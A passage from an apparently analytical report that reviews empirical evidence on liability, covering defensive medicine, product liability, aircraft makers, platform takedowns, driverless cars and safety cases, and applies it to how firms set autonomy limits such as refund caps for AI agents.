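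The timing fits a response to liability better than the size does. A closure moved only about 13 in 100 active-duty patients to civilian care. If treatment became 5% more intensive for only those 13, the group's average would rise by less than 1%. Either the right to sue affected treatment far more for the patients who moved than it would for the average patient, or the closures also changed active-duty care in some other way.

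The main result held when Frakes and Gruber left out each closed hospital in turn. It also held for conditions that can't wait, which they identified by the share of admissions that fell on a weekend. Patients with these conditions have less opportunity to shop around, yet their treatment was still about 2% to 4% less intensive under immunity. LaPointe reports in *Medical Liability Immunity Reduces Defensive Medicine, Costs by 5%* that the effect was stronger in states without caps on damages for pain and suffering. Defensive medicine would produce that pattern, because civilian doctors in those states have more to fear from lawsuits.

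Frakes and Gruber nevertheless call their evidence "suggestive". They observed what doctors did but not why, and they infer the motive from two findings, that patients who could not sue received less treatment and that their health was no worse for it. The second finding is hard to establish. Fewer than one patient in 200 died within 90 days, and about 4% had an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Among people this healthy, immunity could have caused some additional harm without clearly changing the figures. The NBER summary calls the results on quality "not dispositive". It also cautions that military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, which may affect their incentives to order tests.

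In a later study of the same health system, *Public and Private Options in Practice*, Frakes and Gruber found that births away from military bases used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes. The study compares places of treatment, not rights to sue, so it doesn't contradict the earlier one. But it is another reason for caution, because it suggests that higher spending is sometimes worth the money.

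If the 5% really didn't benefit patients, doctors who could be sued were slightly too cautious. No legislature is likely to grant complete immunity for AI agents. If guardrail authors respond as these doctors did, partly reducing their liability might have an even smaller effect.

### Two reforms with opposite effects

Evidence on partial changes in liability comes from American states, many of which have limited how much patients can recover in lawsuits. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) studied elderly patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. After reforms that directly reduced liability, such as caps on damages, medical spending fell by 5% to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

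Differences in age and period may explain why a cap saved as much as complete immunity. The patients under the cap were much older than the soldiers and were treated earlier. Kessler and McClellan later found that managed care, in which insurers control treatment more closely, reduces the use of procedures much as liability reform does, so by the 2000s there may have been less defensive treatment left to remove.

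In childbirth, by contrast, lower liability led doctors to operate more. In *First Do No Harm?*, Currie and MacLeod (2006) used birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 in states whose liability laws changed. They found that caps on damages for pain and suffering raised the rate of caesarean sections by about 5% and preventable complications by 6%.

Their explanation starts from the doctor's incentives. Let B_c and B_n be what the doctor gains from a caesarean and from a natural delivery, e_c and e_n the chance of an error in each, and H the expected cost to the doctor of an error, including the damage to their reputation. The doctor operates if B_c − e_cH is greater than B_n − e_nH, or

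B_c − B_n > (e_c − e_n)H

Caesareans earned roughly double the fee, and Currie and MacLeod say such procedures often take less time too. Suppose that in a borderline case the operation earns the doctor an extra $1,000 and raises the risk of an error by one percentage point. The doctor then operates if an error would cost them less than $100,000. A cap that reduces that cost from $120,000 to $80,000 would therefore lead the doctor to operate. If surgery were the safer choice in borderline cases, the same cap would reduce surgery. Lower liability thus encourages doctors to do what they already prefer, which is only sometimes the cautious choice.

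Currie and MacLeod also studied reforms of joint and several liability. Under the traditional rule, if a doctor and a nurse both make mistakes during a delivery, the patient can demand the full damages from the hospital that employs the nurse. The reforms allowed this only against a defendant who bore at least half the blame. In states that adopted them, caesareans fell by about 7% and preventable complications by 13%.

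To explain the difference, Currie and MacLeod write the doctor's expected liability roughly as

λ × (cost of the doctor's own errors) + (1 − λ) × (cost of the hospital staff's errors)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on the doctor's own conduct. Under the traditional rule, the hospital may pay for some of the doctor's mistakes, and the doctor for some of the hospital's. The reform moves λ closer to 1. Each error that doctors avoid then saves them more, so they take more care and do fewer risky operations. Hospitals have a reason to improve too, because they can escape the full bill by keeping their share of the blame below half.

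The two reforms had opposite effects, although both protect defendants from large payments. This suggests that doctors respond to how closely a payment depends on their own conduct as well as to the amount of liability. Currie and MacLeod find that the law's allocation of liability matters, though they mention that hospitals and doctors could in theory write contracts that made it irrelevant. The language-model provider and its customers write such contracts in Tsoy's model.

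Several details make the causal claim more credible. The rate of complications that a doctor can't prevent, such as breech births, didn't change. Most of the laws covered accidents of every kind, so legislators were probably not reacting to trends in maternity wards. When a court strikes down a cap, the ruling affects births that have already happened, so a doctor who expects such a ruling has a reason to change practice early. Caesareans did fall in the 12 months before courts removed caps. New caps applied only to later births, and doctors did not react to them in advance.

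The result for caps is less secure than the result for joint liability. About 60% of births under a cap were in states that had also reformed joint liability, so the two effects are hard to separate. The rise in complications became uncertain when Currie and MacLeod excluded Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. They also could not measure λ, so they assumed that the reform raised it and found that the data fitted this assumption. Neither reform affected the newborns' Apgar scores, a standard rating of a baby's condition at birth.

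For AI agents, the finding complicates the case for joint and several liability as a way to protect traders when the shop can't pay. A shop that expects the developer to pay for its mistakes has less reason to set the refund limit well. Doctors' insurance usually covers the damages in full, so the reforms could tie liability to conduct without leaving many patients unpaid. Where small shops have few assets and no insurance, the same reforms might leave the traders with the loss.

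### Whether lower liability makes doctors careless

The complications in Currie and MacLeod's study are one sign that doctors take less care when they have less to fear from lawsuits. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) looked for the same effect across hospital care in general, using Patient Safety Indicators, which are official measures of harmful events in hospitals. An earlier draft compared five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not, and found that patient safety generally fell after the caps. The published article links caps to higher rates of preventable harm. Deaths did not increase, according to a report on Black's research by the trade publisher Relias Media.

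Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found no evidence of such a decline in quality after states capped damages or changed the legal standard in ways that arguably excused worse care. But quality may have improved where the law began to expect a higher standard. This would make sense if most doctors already did more than the weaker standard required, so relaxing the standard didn't change their care, while raising it gave some of them a reason to improve. What the legal standard requires may therefore matter more than the size of the damages.

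*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies of liability and quality, most of which found no link between the two. Of 20 studies of deaths outside maternity care, 15 found no link and 5 found limited evidence of one. None of the 7 studies of hospital readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results were more mixed for safety indicators, patient satisfaction and similar measures, with 5 of 12 studies finding a significant link in at least some of their analyses. Of 16 studies of maternity care, 7 found limited evidence of a link.

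Zabinski and Black's article appeared after this review, but it fits the pattern. Where researchers find extra harm, it tends to be injuries and complications, not deaths. Death rates depend heavily on how ill patients were to begin with, so they are a poor measure of small lapses in care. Even so, the evidence that lower liability makes doctors careless is weaker than the evidence that higher liability makes them order extra tests. Based on these studies alone, we would expect a guardrail author to become somewhat lax after a cut in liability, but it would be hard to say how much.

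Lower liability can also increase both benefits and harms. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability* examines surgery for broken shoulders in American states with higher and lower liability. For each percentage point of additional surgery, states with lower liability had a 0.32-point greater increase in successful treatment, but also a 0.21-point greater increase in deaths. Surgeons there may have been willing to operate on patients whom surgeons elsewhere would have refused. The study compares states rather than changes in their laws, so liability may not be the cause. If it is, deciding whether either group of surgeons is too cautious or too lax requires a judgment about how many successful repairs would justify one additional death. A shop deciding whether to let its AI agent handle harder refund cases faces the same kind of judgment,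 with much less at stake.

### Why surveys report so much more

Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in May 2003, and 824 of them (65%) replied. Of those, 93% reported practising defensive medicine, and 92% reported assurance behaviour. Among the doctors who described their most recent defensive act, 43% had used imaging that the patient didn't need.

The survey counts doctors, whereas the military study measures treatment. If 93% of doctors each order one needless scan for every 50 patients, fewer than 2% of patients get one. Many of the tests are also cheap compared with a hospital stay, so a 22% difference in testing can accompany a 5% difference in spending. Similarly, if an AI agent asked for approval much more often, a firm's wage bill might rise only a little while its customers waited much longer.

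Pennsylvania in 2003 was also an extreme case. Studdert's team chose six specialties with a high risk of claims, at a time when doctors were worried about the cost and availability of insurance. Doctors may have exaggerated, since many wanted the law changed. A doctor who orders a scan partly from real uncertainty may still call it defensive. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, a recent survey, points to wide variation between countries, with moderate levels of defensive medicine where liability reform is well established and much higher levels where the legal rules have just changed or are new, as they are for AI agents.

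The natural experiments may instead understate defensive medicine. A doctor who trained among colleagues who scan everybody may keep scanning even patients who can't sue, and comparing them with patients who can sue would miss that habit. A cap on damages also leaves much of the fear in place, because it reduces the payment but doesn't prevent the lawsuit. *Malpractice Claim Fears and the Costs of Treating Medicare Patients* tries to measure the fear itself by linking doctors' answers about malpractice to their elderly patients' bills. Its estimates put defensive medicine at 8% to 20% of costs, although the highest figure assumes doctors have no worries about malpractice, which the study describes as unlikely. Fearful doctors may also differ from others in ways that raise their bills.

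Political claims have gone further. LaPointe cites a former US health secretary who attributed up to 26% of health spending to defensive medicine, and a Congressional Budget Office forecast that a package of strong liability reforms would save 0.3%. The figures measure different things, because reform would remove only part of doctors' fear of being sued. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the military study's team say that defensive medicine is real but its effect on American health spending is limited.

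Avoidance is harder to detect. In Studdert's survey, 42% of doctors had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients with complicated problems. Hospital records cover only patients who were treated, so the military study can't count those whom doctors turned away. A separate study of the supply of doctors, which Newswise also describes, comes closer to measuring avoidance. Three years after states adopted direct reforms such as caps, they had 3.3% more doctors than they would otherwise have had, mostly because of changes in how many entered practice or retired. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a count of useful agents that firms decided not to deploy, which permission logs don't contain.

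Defensive practice also persists because it seems to work for the doctor. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine ‘Work’?* describes research in which higher-spending doctors faced fewer malpractice claims in six of seven specialties. Among internists, those in the lowest-spending fifth had a 1.5% chance of an alleged malpractice incident in the following year, against 0.3% for those in the highest-spending fifth. The high spenders' patients cost roughly $39,000 per stay, against $19,000 for the low spenders' patients. The research adjusted for differences between patients, but it can't show whether the spending prevented the claims or, if it did, whether it did so by preventing mistakes. Still, a doctor who notices the pattern has a good reason to order extra tests, particularly when somebody else pays for them.

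### How far a guardrail author resembles a doctor

American doctors rarely pay damages themselves. As Currie and MacLeod explain, insurers set premiums by specialty and area, regardless of a doctor's record, and claims seldom exceed the doctor's coverage. A lawsuit takes up the doctor's time, causes distress and harms the doctor's reputation, since any payment to settle a claim goes into a national database that hospitals can search. Doctors at military hospitals are even better protected, because a family member who sues over treatment there sues the government.

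In this respect the doctor resembles the shop's employee more than the shop, because the employee worries about a reprimand for a bad refund limit while the employer pays for it. The medical evidence therefore suggests that making the employer pay won't stop individuals from being defensive. The shop itself, if uninsured, has more money at risk than a doctor and so more reason for caution, unless it is too poor to pay. Two surveys link insurance to less defensive practice, though neither shows that insurance is the cause. In Pennsylvania, doctors who lacked confidence in their insurance practised defensively more often. *Comparison of accusations against physicians and the practice of defensive medicine*, a recent survey of Egyptian doctors, associates workplace insurance with fewer needless tests.

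Courts have traditionally judged doctors by professional custom, meaning what other competent doctors do. Doctors can tell from custom roughly what is safe, but custom can also preserve defensive habits. If most doctors order a scan out of fear, one who doesn't looks careless. *The Evolving Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* discusses a new standard from the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, that moves away from custom. The paper suggests that doctors could then abandon outdated practices with less fear of a lawsuit. Frakes and Gruber see a similar problem with guidelines that protect doctors who follow them. If such guidelines copy current practice, they would reassure some doctors but encourage those who now do less to do more.

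People who set refund limits for AI agents have little custom to follow. By Calfee and Craswell's reasoning, this could make them either too cautious or too lax, depending on how widely they think a court's standard might vary. The first customs may well come from developers' default settings. If developers choose defaults mainly to protect themselves, courts could later mistake that caution for reasonable care, and they could just as easily make the same mistake about a lax default that became common. Researchers have begun to test how much credit jurors give for following custom, using mock trials of doctors who use AI.

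Payment is the biggest difference. Many doctors earn a fee for each extra service, so fear and profit both favour the additional test. The shop has to pay staff to approve refunds, so it has a reason to keep approvals few. But the military study suggests that defensive medicine is not mostly about fees, so it may still tell us something about guardrail authors. Salaries are common in the military system, yet Frakes and Gruber still found treatment about 2% to 5% less intensive under immunity in the simpler versions of their analysis, after allowing for differences between individual doctors. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*, a recent Chinese study, also cites behavioural evidence that liability pressure leads doctors to provide more services whatever the payment system.

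Financial incentives also help show which medical evidence applies to which guardrail author. An employee who sends a refund for approval is like a doctor who orders a scan at someone else's expense, and the studies of testing suggest that less blame would make that employee less cautious. A firm that saves wages by giving its agent more autonomy is closer to the obstetrician who earns double for a caesarean. Cutting the firm's liability would remove a reason to avoid the profitable but riskier choice. Lower liability could therefore improve the limits that employees set but worsen those that firms set.

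Military doctors who were immune from lawsuits still answered to their superiors and colleagues and had to face their patients, which may help explain why the patients' health didn't measurably suffer. By contrast, the person who sets a refund limit may never meet a trader, and the limit applies to thousands of refunds before anyone reconsiders it.

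## Manufacturers, carmakers and online platforms: industry studies of liability

A manufacturer decides once, for everyone who buys a product, how safe it should be or whether to sell it at all, whereas a doctor decides separately for each patient. Firms that set the defaults for AI agents are in much the same position as manufacturers. Economists have studied how liability affects manufacturers by counting new products, patents, accidents and departures from the market. A large change in these counts after a lawsuit or a new law is good evidence that liability altered what an industry offered. It is much weaker evidence about whether any one design was too cautious or too lax, because nobody observes the benefit and harm of the versions the firm chose not to make.

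### Liability costs and new products

Lawsuits make risky products more expensive to sell, which discourages firms from launching them, but they also give firms a reason to replace risky products with safer ones. To estimate the net effect, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They related each firm's liability costs, as a share of its sales, to its research spending and new products.

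Viscusi explains in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) that firms with higher liability costs did more research and launched more products, but that this relationship reversed at very high costs. Viscusi and Moore estimated that, at the average liability cost, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%.

Causation could also run the other way, because inventive firms may attract more lawsuits. Viscusi and Moore found that industries with fast technological change had high liability costs, and Viscusi accepts that cause and effect are hard to separate. More new products also don't prove that firms reached the right level of safety, because customers may value the extra safety at less than it costs them.

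*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) gives better evidence of cause because it follows 45 leading medical device makers over time, from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a major group of lawsuits over one type of device, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Its competitors also applied less often for that type, but their decline was smaller. Applications recovered soon after the lawsuits ended, and the decline did not spread to other types of device. The devices firms introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

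Part of the delay may come from the legal risk of improving a product. Lawyers advise firms to be careful about redesigning a product during a lawsuit, because the other side may present the change as proof that the original was defective. American states differ on whether courts admit such evidence. An online shop would have the same worry about cutting its AI agent's refund limit from £2,000 to £500 after a fraud, so blame could keep a lax limit in place for as long as the case lasts.

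Changes in liability costs also give firms poor guidance when they are unrelated to risk. In the mid-1980s, American insurers sharply raised their liability premiums and sometimes refused cover. Viscusi finds no matching rise in the products' danger, and argues that such swings make it hard for a firm to tell which safety measures are worth paying for. The harm may be greatest for new products. Galasso and Luo describe an earlier experiment by Viscusi in which judges preferred an old product with familiar hazards to a new one with uncertain risks, even when the new one was safer on average.

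### The supplier that left the market

The reversal that Viscusi and Moore found at very high costs is easiest to understand through a case in which a supplier stopped selling. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines what happened after an American jaw implant failed. Vitek made the implant using a polymer from the chemical company DuPont. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont earned a few thousand dollars from all of them.

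The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the implant in 1983, and it soon became surgeons' preferred device. Several years later, surgeons began to find that it broke up inside patients and that the surrounding bone wasted away. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, so its patients turned to DuPont, which could afford to pay. In all, 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. At five cents an implant, DuPont would have had to supply 800 million implants to take in that much.

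DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others required buyers to promise reimbursement and prove they had enough insurance to cover it. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers had trouble finding materials, although their products had nothing to do with the jaw implant.

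Galasso and Luo's model shows why a higher price may not keep a supplier in the market. Suppose the material costs nothing to produce, and what buyers would pay for a unit is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a price p, a share 1 − p of them buy. If each sale also brings an expected liability cost of l, the supplier earns

(p − l)(1 − p)

This is highest at a price of (1 + l)/2, where the profit is (1 − l)²/4.

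| Expected liability cost per unit (l) | Best price | Share who buy | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| 1 or more | No profitable price | 0% | 0 |

Once l reaches 1, even the buyer willing to pay the most won't pay enough to cover the supplier's risk. Leaving the market also costs a supplier little if it has other customers. By one industry estimate, sales of polymers for implants were worth 0.005% of the revenue from other industries, so a typical supplier could avoid the whole risk by giving up about that share of its business.

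The cost l includes damages, legal fees, managers' time and the firm's dislike of uncertainty, so a supplier may leave even if it is confident of winning in court. American law already protected suppliers of raw materials that were not defective, and DuPont had told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgment, but it still faced ten years of litigation. The earlier model would predict a very low limit for DuPont, which had almost no share of the benefit and, after Vitek's bankruptcy, a possible share of the harm close to 1. DuPont would have had to defend itself however carefully it sold the material, so it was cheaper not to sell at all.

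Galasso and Luo measured the effect on implant makers using 46,645 American medical-device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared technical categories made up mostly of implants with other categories, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, the implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others, a fall of 36%. The gap grew about fourfold from 1990 to 1995 as more suppliers withdrew.

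The shortage of materials is a likelier cause of the fall in patenting than reduced demand from patients, who may have become afraid of implants. Patenting by American firms fell even relative to patenting by foreign firms, which sold to the same patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not decline.

Galasso and Luo put the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the injuries those devices might have caused. Even so, the withdrawal was probably too cautious. The suppliers refused whole classes of permanent implant, including devices with good safety records, so they can hardly have weighed the benefit and harm of each. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making an implant. Patenting recovered gradually four to five years later, but Galasso and Luo present this as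 an illustration, not a measurement of the law's effect.

They expect the same problem in artificial intelligence and robotics, where harms are hard to predict and many innovators are small firms that could go bankrupt. Suppose a developer charges a small shop £20 a month for a refund agent, and the shop fails after a £100,000 fraud. If the shop's traders can collect everything from the developer, the developer may insist on a safe refund limit, as the economic models predict when the developer can see the shop's setting. But it may also refuse to supply small shops, or forbid its agents to handle money. The shop example did not include this drawback of joint and several liability, which would affect the deployers with the fewest assets.

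An AI developer, however, has more options than DuPont had. It can build a spending cap into its product and check how customers use the product. It may also get a large part of its revenue from business customers. The comparison with DuPont better fits firms that supply a small general-purpose component, such as a software library that thousands of agents use, and don't know what any particular agent does with it.

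### Small aircraft after 1994

The makers of small American aircraft faced lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses rose 775% between 1976 and 1986 and reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. Annual sales fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech stopped making small aircraft, and Piper went bankrupt.

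Owners kept flying the old planes, and some bought home-built ones, which have more accidents. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Liability for unsafe planes may thus have made flying more dangerous by making old ones harder to replace. It is hard to know how much of the collapse in sales liability caused, because the whole industry declined at once, leaving no unaffected makers for comparison.

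In 1994 Congress ended makers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. Lawsuits against a typical maker fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech resumed production soon after the law passed, and Piper emerged from bankruptcy as a new company in 1995.

The law also let Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, study the behaviour of owners and pilots separately from that of makers. A maker can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so any change in accidents when the plane passes that age must come from the people who fly and maintain it. The study followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, allowing for each plane's age and model.

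After owners lost the right to sue the maker, accidents fell by about 11%, from 7.4 a year for every 1,000 aircraft to about 6.6. They fell by almost as much for planes that turned 18 in later years. When Helland and Tabarrok repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall. A narrower comparison, of planes aged 17 and 19, suggested a fall of about 15% but was too imprecise to rule out chance. The estimate in the final version of the study was 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok.

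People who could no longer expect compensation from the maker seem to have taken more care. Helland and Tabarrok found that they were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, and that they flew less. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which was already uncommon, fell by 67%. Since the study counted accidents per plane rather than per hour in the air, some of the improvement came from people flying less. Helland and Tabarrok don't estimate what the lost flights would have been worth to the pilots.

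An aircraft owner is a little like the deployer of an AI agent, because both decide how to use a product that someone else designed. But the pilot is usually on board when a small plane crashes, whereas the loss from a bad refund falls on the shop's traders, who cannot see the limit. Protecting the developer from liability would make the shop more careful only if the traders could still claim against the shop. The 1994 law also left makers liable for a plane's first 18 years, so its effects don't show how they would have designed new planes if nobody could sue them.

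Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found a similar effect in a broader study, which compared American states that limited liability with states that did not. Viscusi reports their estimate that the reforms prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. This is hard to reconcile with Currie and MacLeod's finding that caps on damages increased preventable complications in childbirth. The results may differ because a patient in labour can do much less to prevent an accident than a pilot can.

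### What platforms take down

Online platforms such as YouTube host other people's material and use filters and staff to decide what to leave up. They are therefore the closest established example of firms that are liable for the limits they place on someone else's actions. The law usually punishes them for one kind of error.

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform is safe from damages if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner sends a valid request. If it refuses and is wrong, it may owe up to $150,000 for each work. If it removes something lawful, the user who posted it has little chance of winning a lawsuit. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen platforms and senders of requests. Most of the platforms removed material when they were unsure, and four said they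 complied with every request. One platform that reviewed difficult cases described each refusal as "betting the company".

A newer American law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, applies a similar rule to intimate images shared without the subject's consent. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), platforms have 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The National Law Review observes that the act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith but not one that refuses a request because the image may be lawful, and suggests that platforms may want to remove material early. Congress may have been right to err toward removal here, since a victim suffers far more from such an image staying up than most users would from losing a lawful post. The argument is weaker for copyright, where the harms of removing lawful material and leaving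 up infringing material are more evenly balanced.

Researchers have tested platforms by sending them false complaints. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) describes a Dutch test in which campaigners posted a famous nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, through ten internet providers and then claimed that it infringed copyright. Seven of the ten removed it. In a smaller test, a British provider took down a passage by John Stuart Mill without questioning the complaint. An American provider first asked the complainant for a formal statement under penalty of perjury, which suggests that a small deterrent to false complaints can prevent some mistakes.

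To estimate how often mistakes happen in practice, which tests with fake complaints can't show, Urban and colleagues drew a random sample from 108 million real requests, most of them to Google's web search. They judged nearly 30% to be of questionable validity, and in about one request in 25, the material didn't match the work the sender claimed to own. Google acted on 97.5% of requests at the time, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. If the sample was typical, Google must have honoured more than nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable.

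However, a questionable request isn't necessarily wrong, since a sender may describe the work too vaguely and still point to a pirated film. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also criticizes reports that applied the 30% figure to all takedown requests when the sample came mostly from Google. Google helped to pay for the research, though Urban and colleagues say it had no influence on it. In another study on the Stanford list, which covered requests to remove Israeli websites from Google's search results, at least 88% of the genuine copyright complaints identified clear infringements and only 5% probably did not.

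European evidence is harder to interpret. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) collected nearly 1.3 million comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden, and had lawyers examine those that disappeared within two weeks. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal. The share was highest in Germany, where platforms faced large fines for failing to remove illegal posts. But the data did not show whether the platform, the owner of the page or the commenter had deleted a comment. Platforms also have their own rules against spam and abuse, so they may delete legal comments for reasons unrelated to liability.

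These studies all look mainly at what platforms removed. The Stanford list notes that many of the researchers are particularly interested in free expression, and that there is little evidence on how often platforms leave up material they should remove. Platforms may be too cautious about complaints and still be too lax about illegal material that nobody reports. The studies support the narrower conclusion that platforms seldom question a complaint when refusing it could cost them a great deal and accepting it costs them almost nothing.

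In the interviews, services with loyal communities were more willing to reject bad requests because they depended on their users' goodwill. An experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, also on the Stanford list, used money to create a similar incentive. Users could pay a deposit to challenge a removal before an independent body, and if they won, the platform had to reimburse them. The platforms in the experiment then made fewer indiscriminate removals and judged more cases correctly.

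For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a small payment from the shop to each customer whose valid refund the agent blocked or delayed. A shop needs this incentive less than a platform does, because it already saves wages whenever its agent handles a refund correctly, while a platform earns almost nothing from any single post. The employee who sets the limit but gets no share of those savings is closer to the platform's position.

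### Driverless cars

The maker of a driverless car decides which roads the car may use and in what conditions, so the maker is a guardrail author as well as a manufacturer. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, every vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving must have one organisation, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for making sure it keeps driving safely and legally. This is usually the carmaker or the software developer. The authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, so the regulator has to approve those limits too.

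While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives. The regulator can fine the responsible entity, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and withholding safety information is a crime. Injured people don't have to work out who was at fault, because under a 2018 act the car's insurer pays them first and can then try to recover the money from the maker. This arrangement avoids much of what went wrong with the jaw implants, because the organisation that answers for the car also profits from it, controls its design, and must prove that it has the money to meet its obligations.

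The act also requires the government's safety principles to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard allows some accidents, provided the car does no worse than such a driver would. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is little experience of how cautious it will make the firms.

On 11 November 2026, California barred driverless cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

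California's regulator set the limit there, so the pause in that state isn't evidence of what Waymo would have chosen. Waymo itself decided to pause elsewhere, but it had good reason to expect other states to follow California if it kept driving. Pressure from regulators is therefore the simplest explanation for the timing.

The pause may still have been too cautious if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose that, averaged over all roads, they have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers covering the same distance. If the same were true of freeways, and passengers switched to cars with human drivers, those drivers would have 100 injury crashes for every 20 that Waymo's cars would have had. Waymo would not be blamed for the 80 extra crashes. It is held responsible for crashes in its own cars but gets no credit for the ones it prevents, so it has a reason to pause service too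 readily, even though it loses fares.

An injury rate averaged over all roads would reveal little about freeways, however, and even less about freeways under construction. A car that drives into a closed lane at high speed could kill the people working there, and other cars could repeat the mistake because the whole fleet runs the same software. Barring the cars only from construction sites would have lost Waymo far fewer rides. But Waymo could not rely on that rule if the cars had trouble recognising a closure, whereas it can easily keep them off freeways altogether. A short pause while engineers corrected the fault could therefore be calibrated, and a long one would be harder to defend. To judge the pause, an investigator would need freeway injury rates for Waymo's cars and for whatever its passengers used instead.

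## Safety cases: accident inquiries and regulatory records

Britain's new law on driverless cars requires firms to get approval for their limits before the cars drive themselves. Nuclear power and offshore oil have worked in a similar way for decades, using safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

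### How the method works

The operator of an oil platform first works out what could cause a major accident, such as gas escaping from a pump. It then claims a level of safety for the work the platform will do and supports the claim with calculations, test results and maintenance plans. According to the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare*, the operator typically has to show that it has identified all the risks, has put suitable controls in place and will keep checking that they work.

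The operator sends the safety case to the regulator, in Britain the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which can question or refuse it. Running an offshore installation without an accepted case or failing to comply with one is an offence, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* explains. The regulator must accept a revised case before a material change takes effect, according to Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*.

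A court examines a limit only after somebody has suffered a loss, and it concentrates on the accident that caused the loss, while a regulator reading a safety case can consider accidents that haven't happened yet. Even a shop too poor to pay damages has reason to fear a regulator that can stop it from using its AI agent.

A fixed rule, such as a ban on AI agents paying refunds above £100, also applies in advance and is much cheaper to enforce. But it would suit neither of the two shops in the earlier example, whose calibrated limits were £80 and £120. With a safety case, each shop could argue for its own limit. Many regimes combine the two methods. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, notes that Lord Cullen, whose inquiry led to the offshore regime, recommended both.

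British safety law generally requires an operator to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Courts have long read this to mean that the operator must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If that means k times as large, an operator that treats lost benefit as the cost of a lower autonomy limit will reduce the limit until

B'(x) = kL'(x)

With the online shop's curves, x is then 10/(1 + k). A k of 1 gives the calibrated limit of £100, and a k of 3 gives £50. Extra weight on harm is easy to defend on an oil platform, where people may die, but for refunds it would make the limit too cautious by design.

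A short safety case for the shop's refund agent might look like this, with invented figures.

| Part of the case | What the shop would write |
|---|---|
| Use | Refunds of up to £100 on outside traders' goods, about 50,000 a year averaging £40, with a named version of the AI model |
| Claim | Wrong refunds will cost traders no more than £25,000 a year, and no more than £10,000 on any one day |
| Evidence | The payment key rejects refunds above £100 and stops at £10,000 a day. Hired testers could not get round either cap. Staff found no wrong refunds in a random sample of 240 |
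| Conditions | Staff check 50 refunds a week, traders receive notice of every refund on their goods, and nobody gives the agent another key |
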